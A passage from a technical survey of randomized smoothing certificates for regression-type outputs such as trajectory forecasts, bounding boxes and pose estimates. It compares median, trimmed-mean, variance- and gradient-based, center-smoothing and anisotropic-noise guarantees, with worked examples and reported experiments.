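Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. The most accurate predictor, EqMotion, had the largest certified error. The bounds are still wide for a crowded pavement. The predicted paths collided with another pedestrian in only 9% to 11% of cases, but the certified bounds could not rule out a collision in about half.

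Median smoothing gave considerably narrower bounds than mean smoothing. Mean smoothing required clipping each forecast coordinate to the range that the predictor produced on its training data.

The predictor ran on 100 noisy copies in under 0.1 seconds on one consumer graphics card, which is fast enough for real-time use. But 100 copies leave a large sampling error, which the published algorithm does not account for. If the outputs were normally distributed, setting each bound at 99.9% confidence would make the certificate nearly twice as wide at σ = 0.2, and the collision rates would be even higher.

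The certified bounds are also wider if the attacker can influence more than one person. When the noise covered everyone in the scene instead of only the person whose path the model was forecasting, the typical distance between the final prediction and the edge of its bounds grew from 0.99 m to 1.21 m.

### Certifying that an error stays small

Many predictors return several possible paths, because a pedestrian at a kerb may cross or wait. A coordinate-by-coordinate median could mix these paths into one that nobody would follow. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* avoids this by keeping only the path closest to the truth from each noisy copy. With 20 paths per copy, this reduced EqMotion's final error from 1.13 m to 0.39 m and its bound from 0.99 m to 0.51 m. However, a car on the road cannot identify the closest path in advance, so these figures measure the predictor's quality in tests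 but do not provide a guarantee that the car could use.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify a yes-or-no event instead of a position. For each noisy copy, they check whether the forecast error is below a safety threshold, such as an average of 2 m. If the error is below the threshold with probability at least p, it stays below it for at least half the noisy copies under any perturbation up to σΦ⁻¹(p), the same radius as for a classifier. One version of the test uses only the best of 20 paths, while a stricter version requires almost all the paths (99% by default) to be safe.

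For one pedestrian in the stricter test, with σ = 0.3 and 1,000 noisy copies, Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 m at a threshold of 2 m. Raising the threshold to 5 m did not increase the radius, because 0.73 m is about the most that 1,000 copies can certify at that noise level. AgentFormer, which produces more varied paths, had no certificate at a threshold of 2 m, but its certified radius was 0.25 m at 3 m and 0.70 m at 5 m.

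These radii are much larger than the 0.1 m in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, but they guarantee less. They apply to the share of noisy copies with safe forecasts, but the method returns a single representative path, which could in principle be unsafe. The test also needs the true future path, so it can assess a predictor in advance but cannot certify a new forecast as the car makes it.

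### Why some outputs were more concentrated

Quality scores had by far the tightest certificates. If the scores are normally distributed, an interval width of 4.3% at ε/σ = 2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1% of the score range. A quality score summarises the whole image, so the effects of noise on different pixels can partly cancel out. It is also a single number, so one interval is enough to certify it.

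A box needs four narrow intervals, a stable label and a fixed place in the list. With 2,000 noisy copies and the settings for YOLOv3, the edges of even a perfectly placed square box can have a standard deviation of at most about 9% of its width, which is less than 3 pixels for an object 30 pixels wide. The detector must also find the object in about 95% of the copies. A faint or partly hidden object can easily fail this requirement, even if its edges are steady whenever it is detected.

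Trajectory predictors have far fewer inputs, but small errors in those inputs grow as the forecast extends further ahead. If the past positions are 0.4 seconds apart and a predictor continues the latest speed, moving the last position by 3.3 cm shifts the forecast by about 0.4 m after 4.8 seconds. Filtering out sudden jumps in the past positions should therefore help. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* used a Wiener filter, a standard statistical method for removing noise from a signal. At a final error of 1.2 m, the filter reduced the distance from the prediction to the edge of its bounds from 1.20 m to 0.78 m. The version of the paper published in 2025 uses a diffusion-based denoiser instead.

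## Alternatives to the median: means, trimmed means and balls around the output

Instead of taking the median of a smoothed model's noisy outputs, researchers have tried ordinary means, trimmed means and, for outputs such as boxes or images, the centre of a ball that contains half the outputs. Each method needs its own certificate, and the methods differ in how far an attacker can move the prediction and in what they guarantee.

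### RS-Reg: a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability

RS-Reg, the method of Miri Rekavandi and colleagues, first certifies a base model that runs on a single noisy copy of the input. Because the noise makes the output random, the user chooses both an accepted region for the output, such as 300 to 340 for the edge of a box, and a required probability P that the output falls in it. The certificate gives a radius within which any perturbation leaves the output in that region with probability at least P.

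Write p_A for the probability of an accepted output when nobody has perturbed the input. The certified radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

The proof uses the same bound as the median theorem, but the yes-or-no function equals 1 when the output is in the accepted region. The radius is the perturbation length at which the probability of an accepted output could fall to P. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and P = 0.9, the radius is 0.26. If p_A is below P, the formula gives a negative number, because the noise alone pushes too many outputs out of the region. If a model has several outputs, its radius is the smallest of their radii.

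When P = 0.5, this is the radius of a smoothed classifier with two labels, "accepted" and "rejected". Most users would want a higher P. Even at P = 0.8, an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly, and gets fresh noise each time, might get an unacceptable output on one try in five.

Averaging many noisy outputs removes most of this randomness. As the number of copies grows, the average output follows a normal distribution that narrows around the true mean. After an attack, the average is therefore almost certainly in the accepted region if the true mean is still there, but adding copies makes failure more certain if the true mean has moved outside it.

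Averaging therefore helps only if something keeps the mean from moving too far, and RS-Reg relies on known limits on the output. Suppose every output lies between 0 and 640, and 95% of them are still between 300 and 340 after an attack. The other 5% could raise the mean to as much as 0.95 × 340 + 0.05 × 640 = 355 if they were all 640, or lower it to as little as 0.95 × 300 = 285 if they were all 0. RS-Reg therefore accepts a wider region for the average than for a single output, and 280 to 360 would be wide enough here. If the limits on the output are loose, however, the certified radius for the average can be smaller than for a single noisy output.

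### α-smoothing: trimming before averaging

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean with a trimmed mean, which removes the need for limits. The method, α-smoothing, discards a share α of the n noisy outputs at each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. With 10,000 outputs and α = 0.49, it discards 4,900 at each end and averages the middle 200, so the result is close to the median.

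The certificate comes from counting rejected outputs, meaning those outside the accepted region:

1. Suppose that, after the attack, each noisy output is in the accepted region with probability at least q. The number of rejected outputs then follows a binomial distribution, or is smaller.
2. In the worst case, all the rejected outputs are at the same end of the sorted list. If there are no more than αn of them, trimming removes them all.
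3. Every remaining output is then in the accepted region. The region is an interval, so their average is in it too.

The probability that the trimmed mean is acceptable is therefore at least the probability that no more than αn outputs are unacceptable. For 50 outputs and q = 0.9, this lower bound is 94% at α = 0.15 and 99% at α = 0.2. Without trimming, all 50 outputs would have to be acceptable, and the probability of that is about 0.5%.

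To get a certified radius, the user finds the q that makes the trimmed mean acceptable with probability P, then substitutes it for P in the RS-Reg formula. The table gives the result for 10,000 copies with σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and P = 0.9.

| Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| One noisy output | 0.261 |
| Mean of all outputs, no limits known | None |
| Trimmed mean, α = 0.1 | 0.256 |
| Trimmed mean, α = 0.2 | 0.367 |
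| Trimmed mean, α = 0.35 | 0.481 |
| Trimmed mean, α = 0.49 | 0.571 |

Trimming 10% at each end does not help here, because about 90% of the outputs must then stay acceptable, which is what P already required of a single output. Beyond 10%, a larger α always gives a larger radius, but the prediction uses fewer values. If the outputs are normally distributed, the sample median varies more from run to run than the mean, although both vary little with thousands of copies.

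The probability P applies to the number the user receives and accounts for the randomness of the noisy copies used to compute it, whereas the median theorem applies only to the exact median. For ℓ∞ perturbations, α-smoothing divides the radius by the square root of the number of input dimensions, so the radius for an image is almost zero.

### Locating a camera from a photograph

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on DSAC*, a system that estimates from a photograph where the photographer stood. They used three outdoor scenes from the Cambridge Landmarks collection.

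| Scene | Photographs | Accepted error | P | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | 5 m | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| King's College | 343 | 1 m | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| St Mary Church | 530 | 5 m | 0.9 | 0.1 |

They estimated p_A from 100 noisy copies and made each prediction from ten, with α = 0.35. Since 35% of ten is 3.5, the filter discarded three or four outputs at each end and averaged the remaining four or two. This is also close to a median, despite the lower α.

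The error measure was the distance between the predicted and true positions, plus a penalty of 1.5 m whenever the perturbation was longer than the photograph's certified radius. In all three scenes, α-smoothing gave a lower median error than the base model at every perturbation size. In Great Court, it roughly matched an earlier RS-Reg result that had needed a much wider accepted region for the average.

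The measure mixes accuracy with certification, and the size of the penalty is arbitrary, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy and certification each contributed. The certificates had only 75% confidence, and their radii were small. The certified radius for a Great Court photograph could not exceed about 0.09, even if all 100 noisy copies gave acceptable positions.

Photographs with little or no certificate often had poor lighting, an awkward angle or an obstructed view. Every photograph that the system placed away from the camera's real path had a negative radius. The paper describes the accepted region both as around the system's own prediction and as around the true position. If it was around the prediction, this result suggests that a negative radius could warn of a wrong answer. The result is unsurprising if the region was around the true position, because badly misplaced outputs would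 fail automatically.

A further test on 50 Great Court photographs compared α = 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45. The largest value gave the largest radii and the lowest mean error. The smaller values had a slightly lower median error, but only under small perturbations.

### Bounding the mean with the variance

The mean does not need limits on the output if the user knows how widely the noisy outputs spread. Zhang and Frank bound the movement of the mean using the variance C of those outputs, which is the square of their standard deviation. In their notation, ε is the tolerance for the output, not the size of the perturbation, and R is the perturbation's length. Their formula has a short derivation:

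1. Let L be the density of the noise after the attack divided by its density before. Weighting each original output f by L gives the mean after the attack. Since L averages 1, the mean changes by the average of (f − g)(L − 1), where g is the original mean.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the standard deviation of f times the standard deviation of L.
3. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length R, the variance of L is e^(R²/σ²) − 1.
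4. The mean can therefore move by at most √C × √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1). Setting this equal to ε and solving for R gives the certified radius

R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

Zhang and Frank obtained the same formula with the calculus of variations, a method for finding the function that maximises a quantity. Their derivation also gives the base model that reaches the bound, and this model's output rises exponentially in the direction of the attack.

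For a box edge whose noisy outputs have a mean of 320 and a standard deviation of 10, C is 100. With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.36 can move the mean by at most 26.4, to between 293.6 and 346.4. The bound that used only the mean and the limits of the image ran from 48 to 592. The median's certificate, 305.6 to 334.4, is still narrower.

### How the gradient tightens the bound

The variance does not distinguish a steady slope from random-looking variation, although an attacker can exploit the two by different amounts. Zhang and Frank separate them using G, the gradient of the smoothed model. G equals the average of each output times its noise vector, divided by σ², so it can be estimated from the same noisy outputs.

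One can split the base model's variation under noise into a linear part with slope G and a remainder that has no overall slope. The linear part accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance, where ‖G‖ is the length of the gradient, and the remainder for C − σ²‖G‖². A perturbation of length R moves the linear part by at most R‖G‖. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to the remainder alone gives the total bound

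R‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) × √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The bound always increases with R, so a simple search finds the largest R that keeps it within the tolerance. For a linear model the remainder is zero, and the bound R‖G‖ is exactly how far the worst perturbation moves the prediction. If the smoothed model has no slope at x, the first term is zero, and the subtracted R²/σ² makes the second term smaller than the variance-only bound.

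Using the gradient does not always increase the certified radius. Suppose the tolerance is one standard deviation, √C. Without the gradient, the certified radius is 0.83σ. With the gradient, it is σ for a linear model and 1.07σ for a model with no slope. But it is still 0.83σ if σ‖G‖ is about 0.83√C, because the linear part and the remainder then combine in the worst possible way.

Zhang and Frank tighten the bound further when the output has known limits. They show that the worst perturbation still points along the gradient and that the worst base model varies only in that direction. The search is then over functions of one variable instead of functions of every pixel, and a computer can solve it.

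### The same outputs under each certificate

The table compares the methods for normally distributed outputs. It gives the certified radius as a multiple of σ, assuming that the output distribution is known exactly and the tolerance is centred on its middle. The α-smoothing column gives the limit as the number of copies grows and α approaches one half.

| Tolerance, in standard deviations | Median, percentile bounds | α-smoothing | Mean, variance only | Mean, variance and gradient, linear model |
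|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.69 | 1.27 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.78 | 1.52 | 3 |

The variance-only certificate becomes weaker relative to the percentile-based one as the tolerance grows, because a given variance allows for a few very distant outputs, which a large perturbation could make much more common. The percentiles show directly how far the outputs spread.

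The gap between the first two methods is more surprising, because both return the median at this limit. It comes from their proofs. With a tolerance of one standard deviation, 16% of the outputs are above the accepted region and 16% are below it. To push the median above the region, an attacker must raise the share above it from 16% to 50%. The α-smoothing proof counts the two groups together, as if 32% were already above the region, whereas the percentile bounds treat each end separately. α-smoothing is therefore a poor substitute for median smoothing in an experiment, even at α = 0.49.

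### Tests on rotated digits and faces

Zhang and Frank compared their certificates with α-smoothing on two tasks, using 100 test images for each. In one, a network estimated the rotation of a handwritten digit with a tolerance of 10 degrees. In the other, a pretrained network estimated a person's age with a tolerance of six years. For each method, Zhang and Frank used the noise level that gave the largest mean radius, and for α-smoothing on the age task they also chose between α = 0.35 and 0.49.

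| Method | Mean radius, digit rotation | Mean radius, age |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, using variance and output limits | 0.090 | 1.651 |
| Mean, also using the gradient | 0.210 | 2.152 |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.817 |

On the digits, the mean outperformed α-smoothing only when it used the gradient. Without the gradient, its radius was smaller than that of α-smoothing. At a radius of 0.15, the full method certified 95% of the digits and estimated their rotation to within 10 degrees, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. At a radius of 0.25, the figures fell to 5% for the full method and zero for α-smoothing.

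α-smoothing gave a radius of zero for six of the 100 digits at its best noise level, and for all 100 once σ reached 0.5. It also gave a radius of zero for 59 of the 100 faces. It had a larger radius than the full method on 24 faces, by an average of 0.234. The full method had the larger radius on the other 76, by an average of 1.830.

α-smoothing certifies nothing when the noisy outputs spread widely, because it needs at least about half of them to be in the accepted region. Percentile bounds around the median can still give a positive radius in such cases, as the first row of the comparison for normal outputs shows, so a zero radius from α-smoothing does not necessarily mean that a median would be unstable. Zhang and Frank's main experiments do not include the percentile certificate, so they do not show that the mean with a gradient is better than median smoothing. In their survey of earlier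 work, Zhang and Frank also state inaccurately that Chiang and colleagues discretize the output; the yes-or-no function appears only in the proof.

The radii for age also need to be read alongside the accuracy of the predictions, because all three methods used σ = 0.75, which is very heavy noise for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Zhang and Frank also attacked the full method on the digits at σ = 0.5. For 82 of them, the smallest successful perturbation it found was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. The attack failed to reach the tolerance for the other 18 even at a length of 5, so excluding them understates the average gap. But a stronger attack might narrow it.

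For two digits, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at 0.39 times that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, which they expected to cause some failures at 95% confidence.

### Exact and approximate confidence

Those failures matter more for a certificate based on the mean, variance or gradient than they would for median smoothing. The median's bounds come from a binomial calculation that gives the stated confidence for any number of independent copies and any distribution of outputs. Zhang and Frank instead assume that their variance and gradient estimates are approximately normal, which becomes accurate only as the sample grows. They acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee the stated confidence for a finite sample.

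The approximation was checked on one digit, where the certified radius was within 10% of its large-sample value with 5,000 noisy copies and within 5% with 10,000. But the approximation is least reliable when rare outputs are extreme, and one ordinary example does not test that case.

Suppose a model's outputs are normal with a standard deviation of 10, except that one in 100,000 is a million. A sample of 10,000 copies would contain none of these extreme outputs about 90% of the time. The estimated variance would then be about 100, although the true variance is about 10 million. From that estimate, the variance-only certificate would bound the change in the mean at 13 for a perturbation of length σ. But such a perturbation could make the extreme outputs about 55 times as common and raise the mean by about 540. The median's bounds would still hold at their stated confidence.

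The risk is smaller for outputs with known limits, such as ages or angles, because these extremes cannot occur. It is greatest for outputs with no limits, where the variance-based bound also has its main advantage over the older bound for the mean.

### What each guarantee centres on

Two certificates with the same tolerance can describe different ranges if they are centred on different values. Suppose a woman is 40, the base model estimates her age as 31 from a photograph, and the smoothed model estimates 38. The table shows the range that a tolerance of five years allows around each centre.

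| Centre | Certified range | Available for a new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| True age | 35 to 45 | No |
| Base model's prediction | 26 to 36 | Yes |
| Smoothed model's prediction | 33 to 43 | Yes |

The formal definitions of RS-Reg and α-smoothing centre the ball of accepted outputs on the true value. Their certificates therefore cover accuracy as well as stability, which makes them useful for testing a model on labelled data. But computing one for a new photograph requires already knowing the age of the woman in it.

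When they describe how to use α-smoothing, Miri Rekavandi and colleagues centre the accepted region on the base model's prediction. A user can compute this prediction for any input, but it is not the number the smoothed model returns. In the example, if nearly all the noisy outputs were close to 38, the smoothed model would be very stable but would get no certificate, because few of those outputs would be between 26 and 36.

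Zhang and Frank centre their guarantee on the smoothed prediction. This suits a user who does not know whether someone has altered the photograph they received. If the alteration is smaller than the certified radius, the smoothed prediction for the original photograph is within five years of the one the user sees. The median's percentile bounds work the same way, but they may extend further on one side of the prediction than the other.

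Zhang and Frank point out that if α-smoothing's accepted region were centred on the smoothed prediction, the centre would depend on the random noisy copies, which would break an independence assumption in the proof. Using one set of copies to find the centre and a fresh set to count the accepted outputs should avoid this problem.

### Center smoothing: a ball that holds half the outputs

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) uses separate samples in this way for outputs that are not single numbers, such as boxes and images. The method needs only a way to measure the distance between two outputs. It finds the smallest ball that contains at least half the noisy outputs and returns the centre of that ball. If an output is already outside the ball, moving it further away does not change the prediction, so the method resists outliers as the median does.

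For a perturbation of length 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the guarantee works as follows:

1. Around the smoothed output, find a distance R that contains slightly more than 92.5% of the noisy outputs.
2. After the attack, more than half the outputs are still within R of that point, by the same bound as in the median theorem.
3. The smoothed model now looks for the smallest ball that contains half the new outputs. The ball in step 2 already contains that many, so the radius of the smallest one is at most R.
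4. Each ball contains at least half the new outputs, and one contains more than half, so they must overlap. Their centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. A ball around this output needs at most twice the smallest possible radius to hold half the sample, which weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. But the prediction is always a complete output that the base model produced, unlike a box assembled from the median of each edge.

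When the output is a single number, the guarantee is much looser than the median's. If the outputs are normal with a standard deviation of 10, R is about 17.8 in this example. The prediction can move by up to 36 with the exact centre and 53 with the approximate one, compared with 14.4 for the median.

Center smoothing gives a stronger guarantee than certifying each pixel separately when errors are in different places on different noisy copies. Suppose a model labels each of 10,000 pixels as road or not road, and every pixel has the wrong label on a random 10% of the copies. Certifying a pixel separately requires the same label on at least 92.5% of the copies, so no pixel gets a certificate, and the combined bound allows all 10,000 to change. Yet almost every copy has the right label on about 90% of its pixels. If the distance between two outputs is the share of pixels on which they differ,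 R is about 10%, and center smoothing guarantees that at most about 20% of the labels change. Two typical copies differ on 18% of pixels, so with the approximate centre the guaranteed limit rises to 54%.

Center smoothing also needs only one confidence calculation for the whole output. Kumar and Goldstein note that certifying every pixel separately accumulates uncertainty, which often leaves some pixels of a large image without a certified label.

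Separate bounds on each coordinate can still be tighter when every coordinate varies a little. For 1,000 independent normal outputs with a standard deviation of 1, they limit the total movement to a Euclidean distance of about 46, while the 2R guarantee allows about 65. The choice depends on whether the user cares about each number or the output as a whole.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a pretrained face detector, using 50 photographs of celebrities and measuring distance as one minus the IoU of two boxes. With σ set to half the perturbation length, the median certified distance was below 0.2 for every length from 0.1 to 0.5. For a typical photograph, the predicted box was therefore certified to keep an IoU of at least 0.8 with the box for the clean image.

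That looks far better than the certified AP of about 4% for YOLOv3, but the face certificate compares the smoothed detector only with its own earlier prediction, so it can be tight around a wrong box, while the YOLOv3 figure also depends on accuracy. Matching boxes between noisy copies is also much easier when each photograph shows one prominent face.

Guarantees are weaker for some other outputs. For an image generator, Kumar and Goldstein measured distance with a neural network trained to reflect how similar two pictures look. This distance satisfies only a relaxed version of the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route, so the guaranteed bound loosens from 3R to 10R.

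The sampling margins in center smoothing hold for any number of noisy copies, unlike those for the variance and gradient. The experiments used an overall confidence of 99%. The default settings use 10,000 copies to find the centre and a million to certify it. Even with the smaller samples that Kumar and Goldstein used for some tasks, including the faces, each input took between one and three minutes on one graphics card.

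## What changes when the noise differs by direction

Every smoothing certificate so far has used isotropic noise, which treats all perturbations of the same length alike. Inputs often differ too much for this to make sense. A wind-power model might take wind speed in metres per second and air pressure in hectopascals, and an error of 5 is large for the speed but small for the pressure. Even when inputs share a unit, as pixels do, a model may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others. Anisotropic noise varies in spread by direction, which changes the set of perturbations that a certificate covers.

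### The median certificate for noise with covariance Σ

A covariance matrix Σ describes Gaussian noise of this kind. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the noise in each input, and its off-diagonal entries measure how strongly the noise in two inputs varies together. If the off-diagonal entries are all zero, the noise in each input is independent of the noise in the others, and the spreads σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_d are the square roots of the diagonal entries.

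A change of units makes the noise isotropic again. If the noise has a spread of 0.1 in the first input and 1 in the second, measuring the first input in units of 0.1 gives both a spread of 1. The general derivation has four steps:

1. Write Σ as AAᵀ, where A is an invertible matrix. For independent noise, A has the spreads on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The noise is then AZ, where Z is isotropic noise with spread 1.
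2. Define the rescaled input u = A⁻¹x and the rescaled base model h(u) = f(Au). Both models give the same noisy outputs, because f(x + AZ) = h(u + Z).
3. In the new units, a perturbation δ becomes A⁻¹δ. The square of its length is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.
4. Apply the isotropic theorem to h, with σ = 1 and ε = r.

For every perturbation with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ r², the p-th percentile therefore stays between these two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

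Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

For the median, the percentiles that bound it are Φ(−r) and Φ(r). The rules for finite samples still apply, with r in place of ε/σ. The noise covariance Σ must be the same at x and x + δ, just as σ had to be.

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves the matching certificate for classifiers by bounding the slope of the smoothed classifier. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses the change of units, also for classifiers. The anisotropic median certificate combines these results with the isotropic theorem of Chiang and colleagues.

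The yes-or-no function in the isotropic proof also gives a general way to turn a classifier's certificate into one for medians, because checking whether an output is at or below a threshold is classification with two labels. Suppose the certificate guarantees that a label with probability P remains the more likely one under every perturbation in some region. If a share P of the original outputs are at or below 340, the median cannot rise above 340 anywhere in that region. A second threshold gives the lower bound in the same way. The argument does not depend on the kind of noise.

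The change of units also works for bounds on the mean. Zhang and Frank point out that their variance-only bound is the same for sensitive and insensitive directions. With anisotropic noise, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ replaces R²/σ² in their formula, so the bound depends on direction.

### An ellipsoid and the ball inside it

If the noise in each input is independent, the certificate covers every perturbation with

(δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² ≤ r².

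This region is an ellipsoid that extends rσ₁ along the first input, rσ₂ along the second, and so on. The largest ball inside it has radius r times the smallest spread. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) states its certificate for classifiers in terms of this ball, so the formula does not include the larger spreads of other inputs. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) notes the same limit for noise with two levels. If the noise has no spread in some direction, the certificate covers no perturbation in that direction.

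The shape of the ellipsoid depends on the noise, not on this particular proof. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) derives a different certificate for classifiers, using the variance of their outputs, and gets the same ellipsoid scaled by a different factor.

Eiras and colleagues compare ellipsoids by volume, which they convert into a "proxy radius" equal to r times the geometric mean of the spreads. The proxy radius can be large even when the certificate is weak in one direction. Suppose a colour image has 150,528 brightness values, and the noise has a spread of 0.01 in one of them and 1 in all the others. At r = 1, the proxy radius is almost exactly 1, but the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid has a radius of only 0.01. Hong and colleagues use the same measure and describe it as a supplement to the certified radius, not a formal guarantee.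 Eiras and colleagues also propose a stricter comparison, in which one certificate is better than another only if its region contains all of the other's.

### Matching the noise to the attacker

A linear model with two inputs shows when the ellipsoid is useful. Let

f = 3x₁ + 0.4x₂,

and suppose the attacker's region is an ellipse that extends 0.1 along x₁ and 1 along x₂. These limits might describe two sensors, one of them harder to tamper with.

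Noise with spreads of 0.1 in x₁ and 1 in x₂ has the same shape as this region, which corresponds to r = 1. The noisy outputs are normal with standard deviation √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the certificate extends 0.5 on each side of the median. The bound is exact because an attacker can reach this limit by adding 0.06 to x₁ and 0.8 to x₂, which raises the output by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5.

Isotropic noise certifies a ball, and the smallest ball that contains the ellipse has radius 1. The weights (3, 0.4) have length 3.03, so the certificate extends 3.03 on each side. That is the correct limit for the whole ball, but the ball includes changes of almost 1 to x₁, about ten times the largest change this attacker can make to it.

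If the attacker's region is instead a ball of radius 0.1, isotropic noise gives the exact bound, 0.303. The elliptical noise gives a worse bound, which stays at 0.5 because the smallest ellipse of its shape that contains the ball still extends 1 along x₂.

The table adds a third attacker, who can change x₁ by up to 0.1 and x₂ by up to 1 at the same time.

| Attacker's region | Largest possible change | Bound, isotropic noise | Bound, elliptical noise |
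|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse, 0.1 by 1 | 0.5 | 3.03 | 0.5 |
| Ball of radius 0.1 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.5 |
| Rectangle, ±0.1 by ±1 | 0.7 | 3.04 | 0.707 |

For a linear model, the certificate equals the largest change a perturbation in the ellipsoid can cause. It is too wide only when the ellipsoid contains perturbations the attacker cannot make, so the noise should match the shape of the attacker's region. The scale of the noise doesn't affect the bound, because doubling both spreads halves the r needed to cover that region.

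### Matching the noise to the model

When the model is not linear, the amount of noise in each direction also matters. Suppose a detector places an edge at 320 as long as x₁ stays within 0.3 of its current value and x₂ within 3. Outside those limits it no longer detects the object and returns 600. The table uses exact probabilities to show where the median provably stays at 320.

| Spread in x₁ | Spread in x₂ | Outputs at 320 | Certified region |
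|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 95.4% | Circle of radius 0.254 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 95.2% | Ellipse, 0.250 by 1.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 23.5% | None, because the median is 600 |

Raising the noise in x₂ alone makes the region more than six times as long in that direction and barely shortens it in the other. Raising it in both inputs ruins the prediction. The noise can therefore be large only in directions where the output barely changes.

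The gain disappears if the attacker's region is a ball. In the example, the certified radius falls slightly, from 0.254 to 0.250. Noise with spreads of 0.15 and 1 is the same as isotropic noise with a spread of 0.15 plus extra independent noise in x₂. If the extra noise is treated as part of the base model, the certificate for a ball is an ordinary isotropic certificate for a noisier base model. It improves only if the extra noise concentrates the outputs, for instance by moving most noisy copies of the input away from a small region where the outputs are bad.

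The noise shape that suits the model may also conflict with the one needed to defend against the attacker. An attacker who can change x₁ by 1 can make this detector lose the object, and noise that would cover this attack makes the smoothed model lose the object too. Changing the noise shape cannot remove a weakness in a direction the attacker controls.

How much a real model gains depends on how unevenly it responds across directions. Eiras and colleagues argue that classifiers usually leave room for improvement, because only a few directions around a typical input lead to a nearby change of label. They illustrate this with a two-input classifier with a curved boundary. At one test point, the best ellipse is almost a circle because the boundary bends around the point. At another, the best ellipse is much larger than the best circle.

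For images, Hong and colleagues suggest less noise in the centre, which usually contains the important details, and more near the borders. They warn that such a fixed pattern can reduce performance unless it is tuned to the data. The pattern also seems better suited to classifiers than to object detectors, which must locate objects anywhere in the image.

### Correlated noise

Independent noise can only stretch the ellipsoid along the input axes, but a model may be sensitive to a combination of inputs. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels, an edge detector might respond sharply to the difference between them and hardly at all to an equal change in their brightness.

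Noise that is correlated between pixels can have different spreads in different directions. For example, we can draw two independent numbers a and b from the standard normal distribution, then add 0.707a + 0.071b to x₁ and 0.707a − 0.071b to x₂. The noise in each pixel has a spread of about 0.71, and the correlation between the two is 0.98. The spread is 1 in the direction that brightens both pixels together and 0.1 in the direction that brightens one and darkens the other. The derivation above covers this case because A can be any invertible matrix.

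The difference can be large. Suppose the perturbations that leave a prediction nearly unchanged form an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.1 and 1. If its long axis lies along one of the inputs, independent noise can match it. If the ellipse is at 45 degrees to the inputs, the largest ellipse that fits inside it with axes along the inputs is a circle of radius 0.1, which has a tenth of the area. Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022) object in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* that just rotating the data can make the certificates from *ANCER*, which uses independent noise, much worse.

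Correlated noise can help even when the model is linear and the attacker's region is a ball. The output of f = 3x₁ + 0.4x₂ does not change when x₁ falls by 0.4 and x₂ rises by 3. Noise in that direction can be arbitrarily large without widening the bound of 0.303, provided its spread in the perpendicular direction stays the same. The noise therefore needs to match the threat only in directions that affect the output. Matching it in every direction is still the safe choice for someone who doesn't know the weights.

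The main obstacle is the size of the full covariance matrix, which for a 224 by 224 colour image has about 22.7 billion entries and would take up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each. Labarbarie and colleagues tested correlated noise only on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have just 784 pixels each. They expected it to remain practical on CIFAR-10 but thought ImageNet would be very challenging. *RANCER* (Rumezhak et al., 2023) reported improved results on CIFAR-10 with ellipsoids that need not line up with the input axes. For large inputs, Hong and colleagues suggest simpler matrices, such as ones that allow correlation only within small blocks of pixels.

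Another option is to discard some directions before adding the noise. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer et al. (2023) project each image onto a lower-dimensional space and smooth the classifier there. A perturbation that lies entirely in the discarded directions cannot affect the result, so the certified region is very long in those directions. Pfrommer et al. report certified volumes many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods. However, the model loses any useful information in the discarded directions.

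### Noise that is not Gaussian

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm, but an attacker's limit may be set in a different norm. The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, so a limit on it allows one large change or many small ones. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derive certificates for classifiers under many combinations of noise and norm in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*.

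One of their results gives a simple formula for medians when the noise is independent and has the same distribution in every input. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the noise in one input. For a broad class of distributions, a classifier's certified ℓ1 radius is F⁻¹(P), where P is the probability of its label. The threshold argument then shows that the median stays between the percentiles F(−ε) and F(ε) of the original outputs under any attack of ℓ1 size at most ε. For Gaussian noise, these are the familiar Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

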